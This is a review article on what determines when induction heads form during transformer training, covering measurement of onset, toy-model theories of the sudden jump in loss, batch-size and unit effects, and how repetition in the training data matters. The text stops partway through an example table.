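# What Determines When Induction Heads Form During Transformer Training

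## Induction heads and how their onset is measured

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head raises the probability that "B" comes next. This works for any A and B, so a model with such a head can continue a pattern that first appeared only a few lines earlier. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described induction heads in 2021, in models with only two layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that language models of very different sizes all go abruptly from having no induction heads to having several, early in training. Later research has tried to explain what determines when this happens.

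A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that at first encodes only the token there. The model's layers are stacked, and each one adds something to these vectors. Researchers call the running sum at a position the residual stream. Later layers can read whatever earlier layers added to it.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It gives each of these positions an attention weight, which is larger when the key there matches the query better, and the weights sum to one. The head then averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Most transformers also have multilayer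 perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. In each update, the optimiser changes the model's weights slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of sequences. The number of tokens per update is the batch size (sequences per update) times the context length (tokens per sequence).

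### The two-head circuit

Take the sequence A B C A. The model has reached the second A, at position 4, and the right continuation is B.

The first step happens in a previous-token head in an early layer, which attends from each position to the one just before it. At position 2, the head attends to position 1 and copies the identity of A into position 2's residual stream, in a different part of the vector from the one that encodes B. Position 2 now encodes both its own token, B, and the previous token, A. Likewise, position 3 encodes C and B, and position 4 encodes A and C.

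The induction head sits in a later layer. Its query at position 4 encodes the current token, A. Its keys come from the part of the vector that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 2 encodes A, the key at position 3 encodes B and the key at position 4 encodes C. Only the key at position 2 matches the query, so the head attends there. It copies the token at that position, B, and its output raises B's logit.

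So the identity of B plays no part in the search and is all that counts in the output. The search depends on the token before B, and this is why an ordinary transformer needs two attention layers. In the first layer the vector at position 2 encodes B and nothing about its neighbour, so no key computed from it can match A. (Olsson and colleagues also built a variant that blends each key with the preceding one, and in that variant a single layer is enough.)

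Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well this account describes real heads in two-layer models without MLPs, and published the result as a comment on Olsson and colleagues' paper. Scherlis replaced a head's real attention with an idealised pattern and compared the change in loss with the change from removing the head altogether. The idealised pattern recovered 99% of the difference for the previous-token head, so the account describes that head almost exactly. It describes the induction head less completely. Attention to exact matches (and to the first token) recovered about 65%, and matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%.

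In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a second way to build the circuit, in which an early head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the token after that copy. Because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLPs, they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). The tokens are random so that the repetition is nearly the only clue to what comes next, whereas ordinary text offers others.

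### The original observation

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with one training run for each. Twelve were small models of one to six layers, half with MLPs and half without. Six were full-scale language models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest were controls and variants, including small models trained on a different dataset. They kept 200 snapshots of each small model, one every 50 updates, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model, at doubling intervals.

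A loss curve normally falls steeply at first and then more and more gradually. In the models with two or more layers, the fall briefly steepened again early in training, producing one visible bump in the curve. One-layer models had no bump and never formed induction heads.

To see what changed during the bump, the researchers used a simple measure of in-context learning, meaning the use of information in the input to predict better, with no change to the weights. They compared the average loss at the 500th token of a text with the average loss at the 50th:

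$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

(The difference appears in both orders in the paper; in this one, higher is better.) The score was below 0.15 nats before the bump and about 0.4 nats after it, and it stayed there for the rest of training in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Large models predict better than small ones, but they gain most of that advantage within about the first ten tokens, where this score does not measure it.

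The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same window, and the models' predictions of individual tokens changed as expected. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs in the passage, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" until then.

This evidence does not prove that induction heads cause the whole jump in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may be learning to combine heads across layers in general at this point, with induction heads as one of several results. In small models without MLPs, they could mostly rule this out, because removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. For large models, they showed only that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. The bump in the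 loss curve and the in-context learning score are indirect signs of induction heads, so it is better to date the heads by measuring them directly.

Later sources quote different timings from Olsson and colleagues. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) cites them for a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives 2.5 to 5 billion. Both ranges appear in the original paper. The main text gives roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens for models in general, and the technical details give approximately 1 to 3 billion for the small models.

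Olsson and colleagues do not reconcile the two ranges, but for the small models the lower one fits the training schedule better. They dismiss a change in weight decay at about 5 billion tokens as a possible cause because it came well after the transition. That reason would make little sense if the transition lasted until 5 billion tokens. The same passage places the end of the learning-rate warm-up, at 1.5 billion tokens, within the transition, and the lower range contains that point.

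For the full-scale models, the snapshots are too sparse to show exactly when the change begins and ends. Near the change, they were taken at about 1.1, 2.1 and (for most of the models) 4.3 billion tokens, so the edges of any window are uncertain by up to a factor of two. The paper supports little more precision than "between one and five billion tokens".

The evidence also covers only one way of training. All the models had a context length of 8,192 tokens and saw about a million tokens per update at this stage, and models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The agreement across sizes therefore suggests that size matters little when everything else stays the same. It gives no reason to expect the same token count in other training setups, and Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them that found onsets anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens.

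### Scores for heads and for models

The usual test material is a random sequence of $n$ tokens, written out twice. The prefix-matching score of a head is its average attention, over the second copy, from each token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence:

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. In the sequence A B C A B C, $n$ is 3, and for the second A ($i=4$) the formula uses the attention to position 2, which holds B. A perfect induction head scores close to 1. Aoyama and colleagues use $n=50$, or half the context length if that is smaller, and track the highest-scoring head in the model. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated in four copies, so scores from the two studies are not exactly comparable.

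Attention alone changes no prediction. Logit attribution measures what the head's output does to the logits:

$$C = (x\,W_O)\,U$$

In this formula, $x$ is the head's output, $W_O$ is the matrix that maps it into the residual stream, and $U$ is the matrix that maps the residual stream to logits. $C$ has one entry per vocabulary token. These entries are centred, only the positive ones are kept, and the entry for the correct token is compared with those for the other tokens in the test sequence. The measure captures only the direct path from head to logits, so it misses any effect the head's output has through later layers.

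The other two yardsticks ignore individual heads and test the whole model on the second copy. Accuracy is the share of tokens that the model ranks first, and mean rank is the average place of the correct token in the model's ranking:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{x}_i = x_i] \qquad \text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \text{rank}(x_i)$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the model's top prediction for position $i$.

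In a 125-million-parameter model that Aoyama and colleagues trained, all four measures changed abruptly at about the same time, with accuracy slightly behind. Accuracy lags because it counts only top-ranked predictions, so it rises only once the head's contribution outweighs every rival prediction. If the head moves the correct token from rank 50,257, the last in the vocabulary, to rank 2, mean rank improves enormously but accuracy stays at zero. In runs with a batch size of 512, the model falsely appeared never to learn the task when judged by accuracy, although its mean rank improved sharply.

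The two head-level scores can also diverge. On some artificial data with very frequent repetition, Aoyama and colleagues found models that scored low on prefix matching but high on the other measures. They could not explain this result, but suggest that these models may use a different mechanism.

### Reading an onset off a curve

Every study needs a rule for picking a single onset point from the curve of a score over training time. One rule takes the first moment the score passes a fixed threshold. Another takes the moment of steepest rise. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to the curve, for the initial flat stretch, the rise and the levelling-off, and take the first knot, where the first two segments meet, as the onset.

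These rules can give very different onsets. If a score stays at 0.02 until update 1,000 and then climbs evenly to 0.60 at update 3,000, the first knot is at 1,000, but the score doesn't reach a threshold of 0.3 until about 1,970. If the same climb takes three times as long, ending at update 7,000, the knot is still at 1,000, but the score reaches the threshold at about 3,900, almost twice as late. On a smooth S-shaped curve, the steepest point is near the middle of the climb, so it also comes later when the climb is slower.

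Requiring a minimum number of heads can also leave a model with induction heads but no measured onset. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) dates induction in three models of about a billion parameters to when at least five heads score above a high threshold. One of the three, OLMo, ends training with only three such heads, so it has no onset by this measure.

No rule for measuring onset can recover what happened between two checkpoints. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the public Pythia checkpoints as too widely spaced around the transition to follow it, so its experiments used a small model trained from scratch with frequent checkpoints. Even in the runs of Aoyama and colleagues, checkpoints are 100 million tokens apart after the first 100 million tokens of training.

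### Updates and tokens

The horizontal axis matters as much as the rule. Aoyama and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with a context length of 1,024 tokens and different batch sizes, and averaged the onsets over three random seeds:

| Batch size | Tokens per update | Onset in updates | Onset in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16,384 | about 3,210 | about 53 million |
| 512 | 524,288 | about 810 | about 426 million |

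The larger batch brings the onset forward by a factor of four when counted in updates but delays it by a factor of eight when counted in tokens, because each update uses 32 times as much text. Since the computation in a given model grows roughly with the number of tokens, the onset that comes earlier in updates also takes more computation. A claim that some setting makes induction heads form earlier is therefore ambiguous unless it includes the unit.

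The choice of unit also changes how far apart two studies seem. At about a million tokens per update, the 1 to 3 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues report for their small models equal roughly 1,000 to 3,000 updates. That is close to the range in the table, although the token counts differ by a factor of up to about fifty.

### Whether, when and how strongly

Studies of induction heads often use one number to answer separate questions: whether the heads form, when they start to form, how fast they grow, and how strong they become.

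A training run can show only whether an induction head forms within the length of that run, since a head that is absent after a billion tokens might have appeared after two billion. Judging whether one has formed also requires a chance baseline, because a four-token context has so few positions to attend to that even random attention produces high scores. In simulations by Aoyama and colleagues, a score must reach 0.72 to be significantly above chance at the 1% level in a context of four tokens, compared with 0.16 in a context of 16.

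Aoyama and colleagues distinguish "shifting", a move of the first knot, which marks the onset, from "slanting", a change in the slope after it. When they raised the share of training passages that contain a repeated pair of tokens, the scores climbed more steeply, but the onset did not shift by a statistically significant amount. A study that defined onset as the point where the score crosses a threshold could easily have reported the same result as an earlier onset.

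Final strength is the hardest of these measures to interpret, because it depends on how much training is left after the onset. Aoyama and colleagues found that models trained with larger batches ended up with weaker induction heads, but this may be partly because the heads had fewer updates in which to strengthen. Every run lasted one billion tokens. At a context length of 1,024, that is about 61,000 updates with a batch size of 16, nearly all of them after the onset. With a batch size of 512, it is about 1,900 updates, and the heads start to form only after about 810 of them.

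## Why the heads form suddenly

A previous-token head does not lower the loss by itself, because it changes no predictions until a later head reads its output. An induction head has nothing to match its query against until a previous-token head exists. Gradient descent only follows immediate reductions in the loss, so at first there is very little gradient to build either head. This is the usual explanation of the long wait and the sudden drop in loss, and it is roughly right, but if each head were entirely useless without the other, neither would ever form. Work on small models has shown how training begins to build the heads and why the effect takes so long to become visible.

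### The wait and the jump in a small network

*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2023) studies a classification task. Each input is a list of eight item-label pairs followed by a target item, and the network must give the target's label, one of 32. Items are noisy copies of class vectors. At least one of the eight listed items belongs to the target's class, so the network can find the answer in the list (in-context learning). It can also memorise each class's label (in-weights learning). To study in-context learning, Reddy built many of the training sequences (80% in one experiment) from new classes with random labels, so that memorised labels don't help.

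The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small MLP classifier. Its accuracy on new classes rose slowly for a long time and then jumped to 100%.

Reddy tracked four quantities through training. Two describe the induction circuit: the attention from each token to the one before it in the first layer, and the attention from the target to the correct label in the second. Both rose sharply at the jump. The other two describe a cruder skill: how often the network names any label in the list, and how much the target attends to labels of any kind. These rose during the slow phase, as the network learned to guess among the eight labels in the list instead of all 32, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8.

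To find out whether the circuit needs this cruder skill, Reddy built a minimal model. Each token has a content vector $u$ and an empty buffer $b$. The first layer fills the buffers with a weighted average of earlier contents, and the second compares the target's content with the buffers:

$$b_i=\sum_{j\le i} q^{(1)}_{ij}\,u_j \qquad q^{(1)}_{ij} = \frac{e^{p\,\delta_{i-1,j}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{p\,\delta_{i-1,k}}} \qquad q^{(2)}_{ij} = \frac{e^{m\,b_j\cdot u_i}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{m\,b_k\cdot u_i}}$$

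Here $\delta_{i-1,j}$ is 1 if token $j$ comes just before token $i$, and 0 otherwise. The parameter $p$ sets how strongly a token attends to the previous one, and $m$ sets how strongly a match attracts the target's attention. (Reddy calls them $\beta_1$ and $\alpha$.) The classifier receives the target's content and the average of the contents, weighted by $q^{(2)}$.

A third parameter let the target attend to labels in general. When Reddy fixed it at zero, the jump still happened, so the jump does not require that kind of attention. Reddy then cut the number of labels to eight, so that every label appears in every list and guessing among the listed labels gains nothing. Only two of six runs found the in-context solution, and the other four drifted slowly into a poor minimum. Learning to name labels from the list therefore helps the circuit form, even though it involves no matching.

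### What sets the length of the wait

In a further simplification, Reddy replaced the classifier with a single number, $r$ here, for how strongly it favours a label whose vector it receives over the other labels. With $N$ pairs in the list and $L$ labels in all, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\!\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,r \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,r \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}$$

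The quantity $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the list, and $z'$ is its lead over the labels not in the list. Both depend on $y$, the target's attention score for the correct label, which is the product of $m$ and the share of a label's first-layer attention that goes to its own item. The landscape is so uneven because the parameter $p$ is inside an exponential that is itself inside another exponential.

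At the start, all three parameters are zero. The slope of the loss with respect to $m$ contains a factor of $r$, so it is zero too. The slope with respect to $p$ contains both $r$ and $m$. Only $r$ has anything to go on:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r} = -\frac{L-N}{L\,(2N+1)}$$

Training can start because an untrained attention head returns the average of everything in the input. That average includes the correct label at a strength of one part in $2N+1$, and the classifier can use it to reduce the loss by ruling out labels that are missing from the input. With 32 labels and eight pairs, the slope is about 0.044. But while $p$ and $m$ stay near zero, $z$ does too, so $r$ can only reduce the loss from $\ln 32$ to $\ln 8$ (from 3.47 to 2.08 nats).

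Meanwhile, the growth of $r$ gives the loss a slope in $m$, and the growth of $m$ gives it a slope in $p$. As $p$ rises, the share of a label's attention that goes to its own item increases from one ninth towards one. This can multiply $y$, which is an exponent, by up to nine. Each parameter now speeds up the growth of the others, and the loss drops abruptly.

In this model, most of the wait is the time $r$ takes to grow. More pairs in the list slow this growth by diluting the average, and a smaller surplus of labels also slows it. At $L=N$ the slope is zero and the starting point is a saddle, a flat spot from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Tiny differences then decide whether training reaches the circuit or the poor minimum. Language models should be far from this case, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is much larger than the set of tokens in a typical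 training sequence.

The slow growth of $r$ may not carry over to language models. Many of them use weight tying, in which the same matrix embeds input tokens and scores output tokens. Reddy points out that this could line up the outputs with the labels from the start and make the slow phase unnecessary. Any remaining delay would then have to come from $m$ and $p$.

### Supplying parts in advance

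Reddy's four measurements come from ordinary training, so they show which quantities rise together, but causes are harder to infer from them. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened directly by forcing some of a network's internal activations to their ideal values from the first update and observing how the rest of the network learned. They call this clamping and compare it to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists switch particular neurons on and off with light.

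They explain the logic with a toy model in which three vectors have to reproduce a target through their product:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b},\mathbf{c})=\frac12\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^{*}_i b^{*}_j c^{*}_k-a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

The gradient for each vector contains the product of the other two, so all the gradients are zero when the vectors are zero. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ from there in the best direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^3$. With two vectors it would be $\varepsilon^2$, which is far larger when $\varepsilon$ is small. When Singh and colleagues clamp one vector to its final value, learning is faster but still abrupt. When they clamp two, the loss falls smoothly from the start.

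The size of the effect is easy to calculate with single numbers in place of vectors. Suppose the target product is 1 and each number still to be learned starts at either 0.01 or 0.005. The table gives the time to reach 0.5 under continuous gradient descent for each starting value.

| Numbers left to learn | Time from 0.01 | Time from 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Two | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Three | 98 | 198 |

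With three interacting parts, almost all of the time goes into leaving the neighbourhood of zero, and halving the starting values doubles the wait.

The real experiments used transformers with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each input consisted of two image-label pairs, followed by a query image showing the same character as one of the two. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them could not help. In ordinary training, accuracy plateaued at 50%, when the network had learned to choose between the two labels present, the same crude skill as in Reddy's task. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99%.

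| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one head | That head's output, matching, copying | Almost the same as with nothing supplied |
| Previous-token attention and the head's output | Matching, copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
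| Copying | Previous-token head, matching | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| Correct attention in the second layer | Copying | Smooth exponential fall, no plateau |

The iteration counts measure how long the drop took, not when it began. But the plateau also shrank, and it disappeared when the correct second-layer attention was in place. Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. The model learns each part quickly and smoothly when the other two are present. The parts correspond roughly to Reddy's $p$, $m$ and $r$, although Singh and colleagues present them as a different set. Earlier accounts of the circuit mostly treated copying as easy, but in these experiments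 it was one of the causes of the delay. Separating the parts also helps explain the effects of the data, since more classes slow only the matching and more labels slow only the copying.

The second row of the table shows that, surprisingly, giving the model a perfect previous-token pattern hardly changed when the drop occurred. One likely reason is that the inputs were so short. With two pairs, an untrained first-layer head already gives each label's own item a quarter to a half of the label's attention, so perfect attention is only a modest improvement. The same pattern might help much more in a context of a thousand tokens. When Singh and colleagues forced the pattern on all eight first-layer heads, learning became much slower. They attributed this to some of those heads normally helping with the copying.

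The experiments clamped activations because fixing weights gave misleading results. A new network given the finished first layer of another run learned much faster if both runs had started from the same random weights. A first layer can write its output into the residual stream in many equivalent ways, and the second layer has to learn to read the particular one it gets.

Extra heads also made the drop in loss come earlier. With seven of the eight second-layer heads switched off throughout training, the network still solved the task, whichever head remained, but the drop came later, by an amount that depended on the head. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to become an induction head in the full network.

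Clamping also shows that a sharply rising score can be misleading. Singh and colleagues gave the network perfect second-layer attention at successive checkpoints of an ordinary run and measured how well it copied. Copying appeared to improve suddenly. In the clamped run, where the network had only copying to learn, it improved smoothly from the start. A part that seems to form abruptly in ordinary training may have had no gradient until the other parts it depends on had formed.

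### The order in which the parts form

Clamping identifies the parts but gives no formula for how they grow when they all learn at once. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived one in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. In their task, the model again sees $N$ item-label pairs and must give the label of one of the items. The items, labels and position vectors are new random vectors in every sequence. A fixed matrix $M$ maps each item's position vector to its label's position vector, which gives the first layer a fixed relation to learn. The transformer has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output. Each attention layer appends its result to the vector at a position instead of adding it, which keeps different kinds of information separate.

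For vectors of length $D$, this model has $28D^2$ weights, or 28,672 when $D$ is 32. Muşat and colleagues proved that training moves the weights along only 19 directions, whatever the values of $D$ and $N$. If all weights start at zero, applying the same rotation $E$ to every item and label vector leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the data have no preferred direction. The rotation turns each block $G$ of the gradient that links contents to contents into $E^{\top}GE$, so $G$ must equal $E^{\top}GE$ for every rotation. This makes $G$ a multiple of the identity matrix. (Flipping the sign of one coordinate forces the off-diagonal entries to be zero, and swapping two coordinates forces the diagonal entries to be equal.) By similar reasoning, blocks that link positions can also contain a multiple of $M$, and blocks that mix contents with positions must be zero. Every update therefore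 adds multiples of the same few matrices, with three coefficients for the first layer, twelve for the second and four for the output.

In an experiment, only three of the 19 numbers became large, the three that make up an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the label whose item matches, and one makes the model output that label. Muşat and colleagues identify them with the three parameters of Reddy's model, so we can reuse the letters $p$, $m$ and $r$. When they trained these three alone, the head emerged in nearly the same way and slightly sooner.

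With only three numbers to follow, the loss has an exact formula:

$$\mathcal{L}=r^2\,\frac{s^2+2N-1}{(s+2N-1)^2}-\frac{2rs}{s+2N-1}+1 \qquad s=\exp\!\left(\frac{m\,e^{p}}{e^{p}+2N-2}\right)$$

The fraction in the exponent is the attention that the correct label gives to its own item, and $s/(s+2N-1)$ is the attention that the query gives to the correct label. Following the gradient in continuous time gives

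$$\frac{dr}{dt}=\frac{2s}{s+2N-1}-2r\,\frac{s^2+2N-1}{(s+2N-1)^2}$$

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{2(2N-1)\,s\,e^{p}}{e^{p}+2N-2}\left(\frac{r}{(s+2N-1)^2}-\frac{r^2(s-1)}{(s+2N-1)^3}\right)$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{m\,(2N-2)}{e^{p}+2N-2}\,\frac{dm}{dt}$$

At the start, $r$ grows at a rate of $1/N$, and the other two parameters do not move. As in Reddy's model, learning starts from a diluted average that contains the right answer. Once $r$ has grown, $m$ can follow, because even an untrained first layer mixes a little of each item into its own label. That signal is weaker by a further factor of about $N$. $p$ grows last, because its speed is always less than $m$ times the speed of $m$, so it lags behind while $m$ is below 1. Muşat and colleagues proved that, for long enough contexts, the output parameter reaches 1/2 first, then the matching parameter, then the parameter for attention to the previous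 item. The total time grows with the square of the number of pairs.

The equations also show why the change looks sudden. The following figures come from an approximate solution for a context of 100 pairs. The wait ends when the query gives half of its attention to the correct label.

| Share of the wait over | $m$ | $p$ | Label's attention to its own item | Query's attention to the correct label | Loss |
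|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 69% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.994 |
| over 99% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 25% | 1% | 0.98 |

Uniform attention would be 0.5% in both columns. The parameters grow steadily throughout the plateau, but attention depends on them exponentially and the target token competes with about 200 others. The growth therefore hardly shows in the loss or the second layer's attention until the last few per cent of the plateau.

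Muşat and colleagues count an induction head as present once all three parameters exceed 1/2. In this example, that happens in the second row, about two thirds of the way through the wait, when nobody inspecting the attention patterns would find a head. Their result on how the time grows with context length should still hold under a stricter criterion, because the later stages take a similar multiple of the same unit. The order in which the parts form depends on what is measured. Matching comes before attention to the previous token when measured by parameters, but the previous-token pattern appears first when measured by attention. In the last row, that pattern is at 25% while the query's attention is still at 1%. The order measured by attention is the one that matters for using previous-token heads as an advance signal.

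In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) found that learning runs from the output backwards. They trained simplified two-layer transformers on sequences of characters. Most characters followed the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, but a few trigger characters were each followed by the same character throughout a sequence, and that character changed between sequences. The models learned the general letter-pair statistics first and the induction head later. Within the head, they learned the output weights first, while attention was still nearly uniform, and then the attention weights. Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as a memory that stores pairs of vectors, and they show that a few gradient steps, taken from the top layer down, are enough to store the right pairs.

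*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) explains how the first layer learns which positions to attend to. In the paper's task, every sequence follows its own random transition rules, and each token depends on one earlier position, its parent. The paper proves that the gradient of the first layer's attention matrix measures how much information each pair of positions shares. Information can only be lost as it passes along a chain of tokens, so each position shares the most information with its parent, and the gradient is largest for those pairs. If every token depends on the one before it, the first layer becomes a previous-token head.

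Both theories explain what each layer learns and where its signal comes from, but neither can predict when induction heads form, because both train the layers in stages. In an ordinary run all the layers train together, and the theories don't show how long each layer's learning is delayed by the others.

### What the proofs leave out

The 19-dimensional result needs the first three assumptions in this table. The result on the order needs the rest as well.

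| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Zero initialisation: all weights start at exactly zero | Random starting weights, and with them every difference between seeds |
| Population loss: each update uses the average over all possible sequences | Batches and their noise, any effect of batch size, and memorising a finite training set |
| Isotropic data: no direction among the vectors is special | Common and rare tokens, tokens with similar meanings, and fixed associations worth storing in the weights |
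| Gradient flow: training is continuous, with a learning rate of one | Step size, warm-up, and optimisers such as Adam that rescale each weight's gradient |
| Only three parameters can learn | The other 16, which made little difference in the experiments |
| Orthonormal inputs: all the vectors are at right angles and have length one | Overlap between tokens, which is unavoidable when the vocabulary is larger than the vectors are long |
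| The query always matches the last pair | Answers further back in the context |

Some of these simplifications look harmless. Muşat and colleagues trained the same model with ordinary batches of random data and found the predicted structure in its weights. They also trained a more standard two-layer transformer with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, and its weight matrices showed the same pattern with some noise.

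Zero initialisation and isotropic data are more limiting assumptions. Zero initialisation makes every run of a given setup identical. Isotropic data removes the competition between looking a label up and remembering it, which Reddy's task was partly designed to study. The gradient flow assumption matters for predicting how many updates pass before the heads form. For plain gradient descent with small steps, one unit of time equals one divided by the learning rate, in updates. This conversion fails for Adam and similar optimisers, which are used to train language models. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, so a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient can still move at nearly full speed. A plateau caused by tiny gradients might therefore be much shorter under Adam, although the networks that Singh and colleagues trained with Adam still had a long one.

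### A threshold in the data is not a date

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) takes a different, Bayesian approach to the suddenness. It studies only the first half of the circuit, using a single attention layer that has to output the previous token at every position. The theory calculates which attention pattern is most probable, given a prior over the weights and $P$ training sequences.

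With standard softmax attention, the best attention pattern changes abruptly as the number of sequences $P$ grows. Below a critical $P$, the best pattern spreads attention almost evenly, and above that value it attends to the previous token. The two patterns are separate minima, and at the critical $P$ the second becomes deeper than the first, which physicists call a first-order transition. For sequences of $T$ tokens and a fixed vocabulary, the critical $P$ grows roughly as $T\ln^2 T$. In one setting it was about 300, and networks trained with Adam switched close to the predicted value. Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, first learns to attend to all tokens equally and then shifts gradually to the previous token as $P$ grows.

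This threshold is an amount of data and does not give a training time. The theory describes where training should end up with a fixed set of $P$ sequences, and Lavie and colleagues treat whether an optimiser gets there as a separate question. A model with too few sequences should not settle on the pattern however long it trains. With enough sequences it should eventually do so, but the theory does not specify how many updates that takes. In language-model pretraining the text is mostly new, so the amount of data seen rises with every update. Even so, the threshold would give a training time only if the model were always close to its final state for the data seen so far, and during a plateau it is not.

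Lavie and colleagues also argue that a first-order transition gives no warning, which would make it impossible to predict the arrival of copying from anything observable. This holds for their comparison of finished models trained on different amounts of data. Within a single run, however, $m$ and $p$ grow throughout the plateau in the equations of Muşat and colleagues, and someone who knows which directions in the weights to look at could observe that growth. Lavie and colleagues note that a formula for how a waiting time grows cannot establish whether a change is a true phase transition or merely a fast one.

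All these theories assume that the data stay the same throughout training and that the suddenness comes from the learning. In a real language model, the suddenness could instead come from a burst of especially useful examples in the training text just before the heads form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested this by estimating how much individual training samples contributed to induction heads. The influential samples were spread evenly over training, even though the induction score jumped. The heads were emerging between updates 1,400 and 1,500, and influential samples moved into that window from earlier or later in training worked better there than random ones. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in that window.

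That result fits a slow accumulation that produces a sharp gain only late. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* interprets it as evidence of a critical number of training tokens, but tokens and updates increase together within a run, so the result fits a critical number of updates equally well.

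## Repeated patterns in the training data

In the minimal models, every training sequence contains the answer, so looking back at earlier tokens always helps. In ordinary text, many tokens occur only once in a passage, and a token that recurs is often followed by a different token the second time. If copying helps less often, the gradient that builds the circuit should be weaker, and induction heads might form later, grow more slowly or not form at all. Experiments that change the training data suggest that these three outcomes don't always occur together.

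### Burstiness

Words in natural text are bursty, meaning that a name that is rare overall may occur ten times on one page. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether burstiness encourages in-context learning. The experiments used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight image-label pairs followed by a query image, and a 12-layer transformer had to give the query's label.

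Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could always memorise the answer. In a bursty sequence, the query's character also appeared three times among the eight pairs in the context, so the network could copy the label from there instead. A second character appeared three times too, so the network could not succeed by choosing the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were chosen at random, and the context rarely contained the answer.

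Chan and colleagues then tested the two abilities separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the network two characters it had never seen, with four examples of each and randomly assigned labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters and left the query's character out of the context, so guessing would be right about 1 time in 1,600. Networks trained on a larger share of bursty sequences were better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning. Some networks acquired in-context learning early in training and then partly lost it as they memorised more labels.

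The experiment shows how much in-context learning a network acquires, but gives little evidence about when that learning starts. Chan and colleagues didn't look for induction heads, and a network that reaches higher accuracy doesn't necessarily start improving earlier. In a bursty sequence, an image also recurs and is followed by the same label each time, and these two properties could have separate effects.

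### Frequency and reliability

Aoyama and colleagues measure these properties separately. Repetition frequency is the share of tokens in a sequence that have already occurred in it. Repetition reliability is the probability that a repeated token has the same successor as before. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, with $c(w)$ the count of token $w$ and $c(b)$ the count of the adjacent pair $b$:

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0) \qquad \text{reliability}=\frac{\sum_b \max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_w \max(c(w)-1,\,0)}$$

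Their example is the sequence A B C D E F A B E F:

| Token | A | B | C | D | E | F | A | B | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
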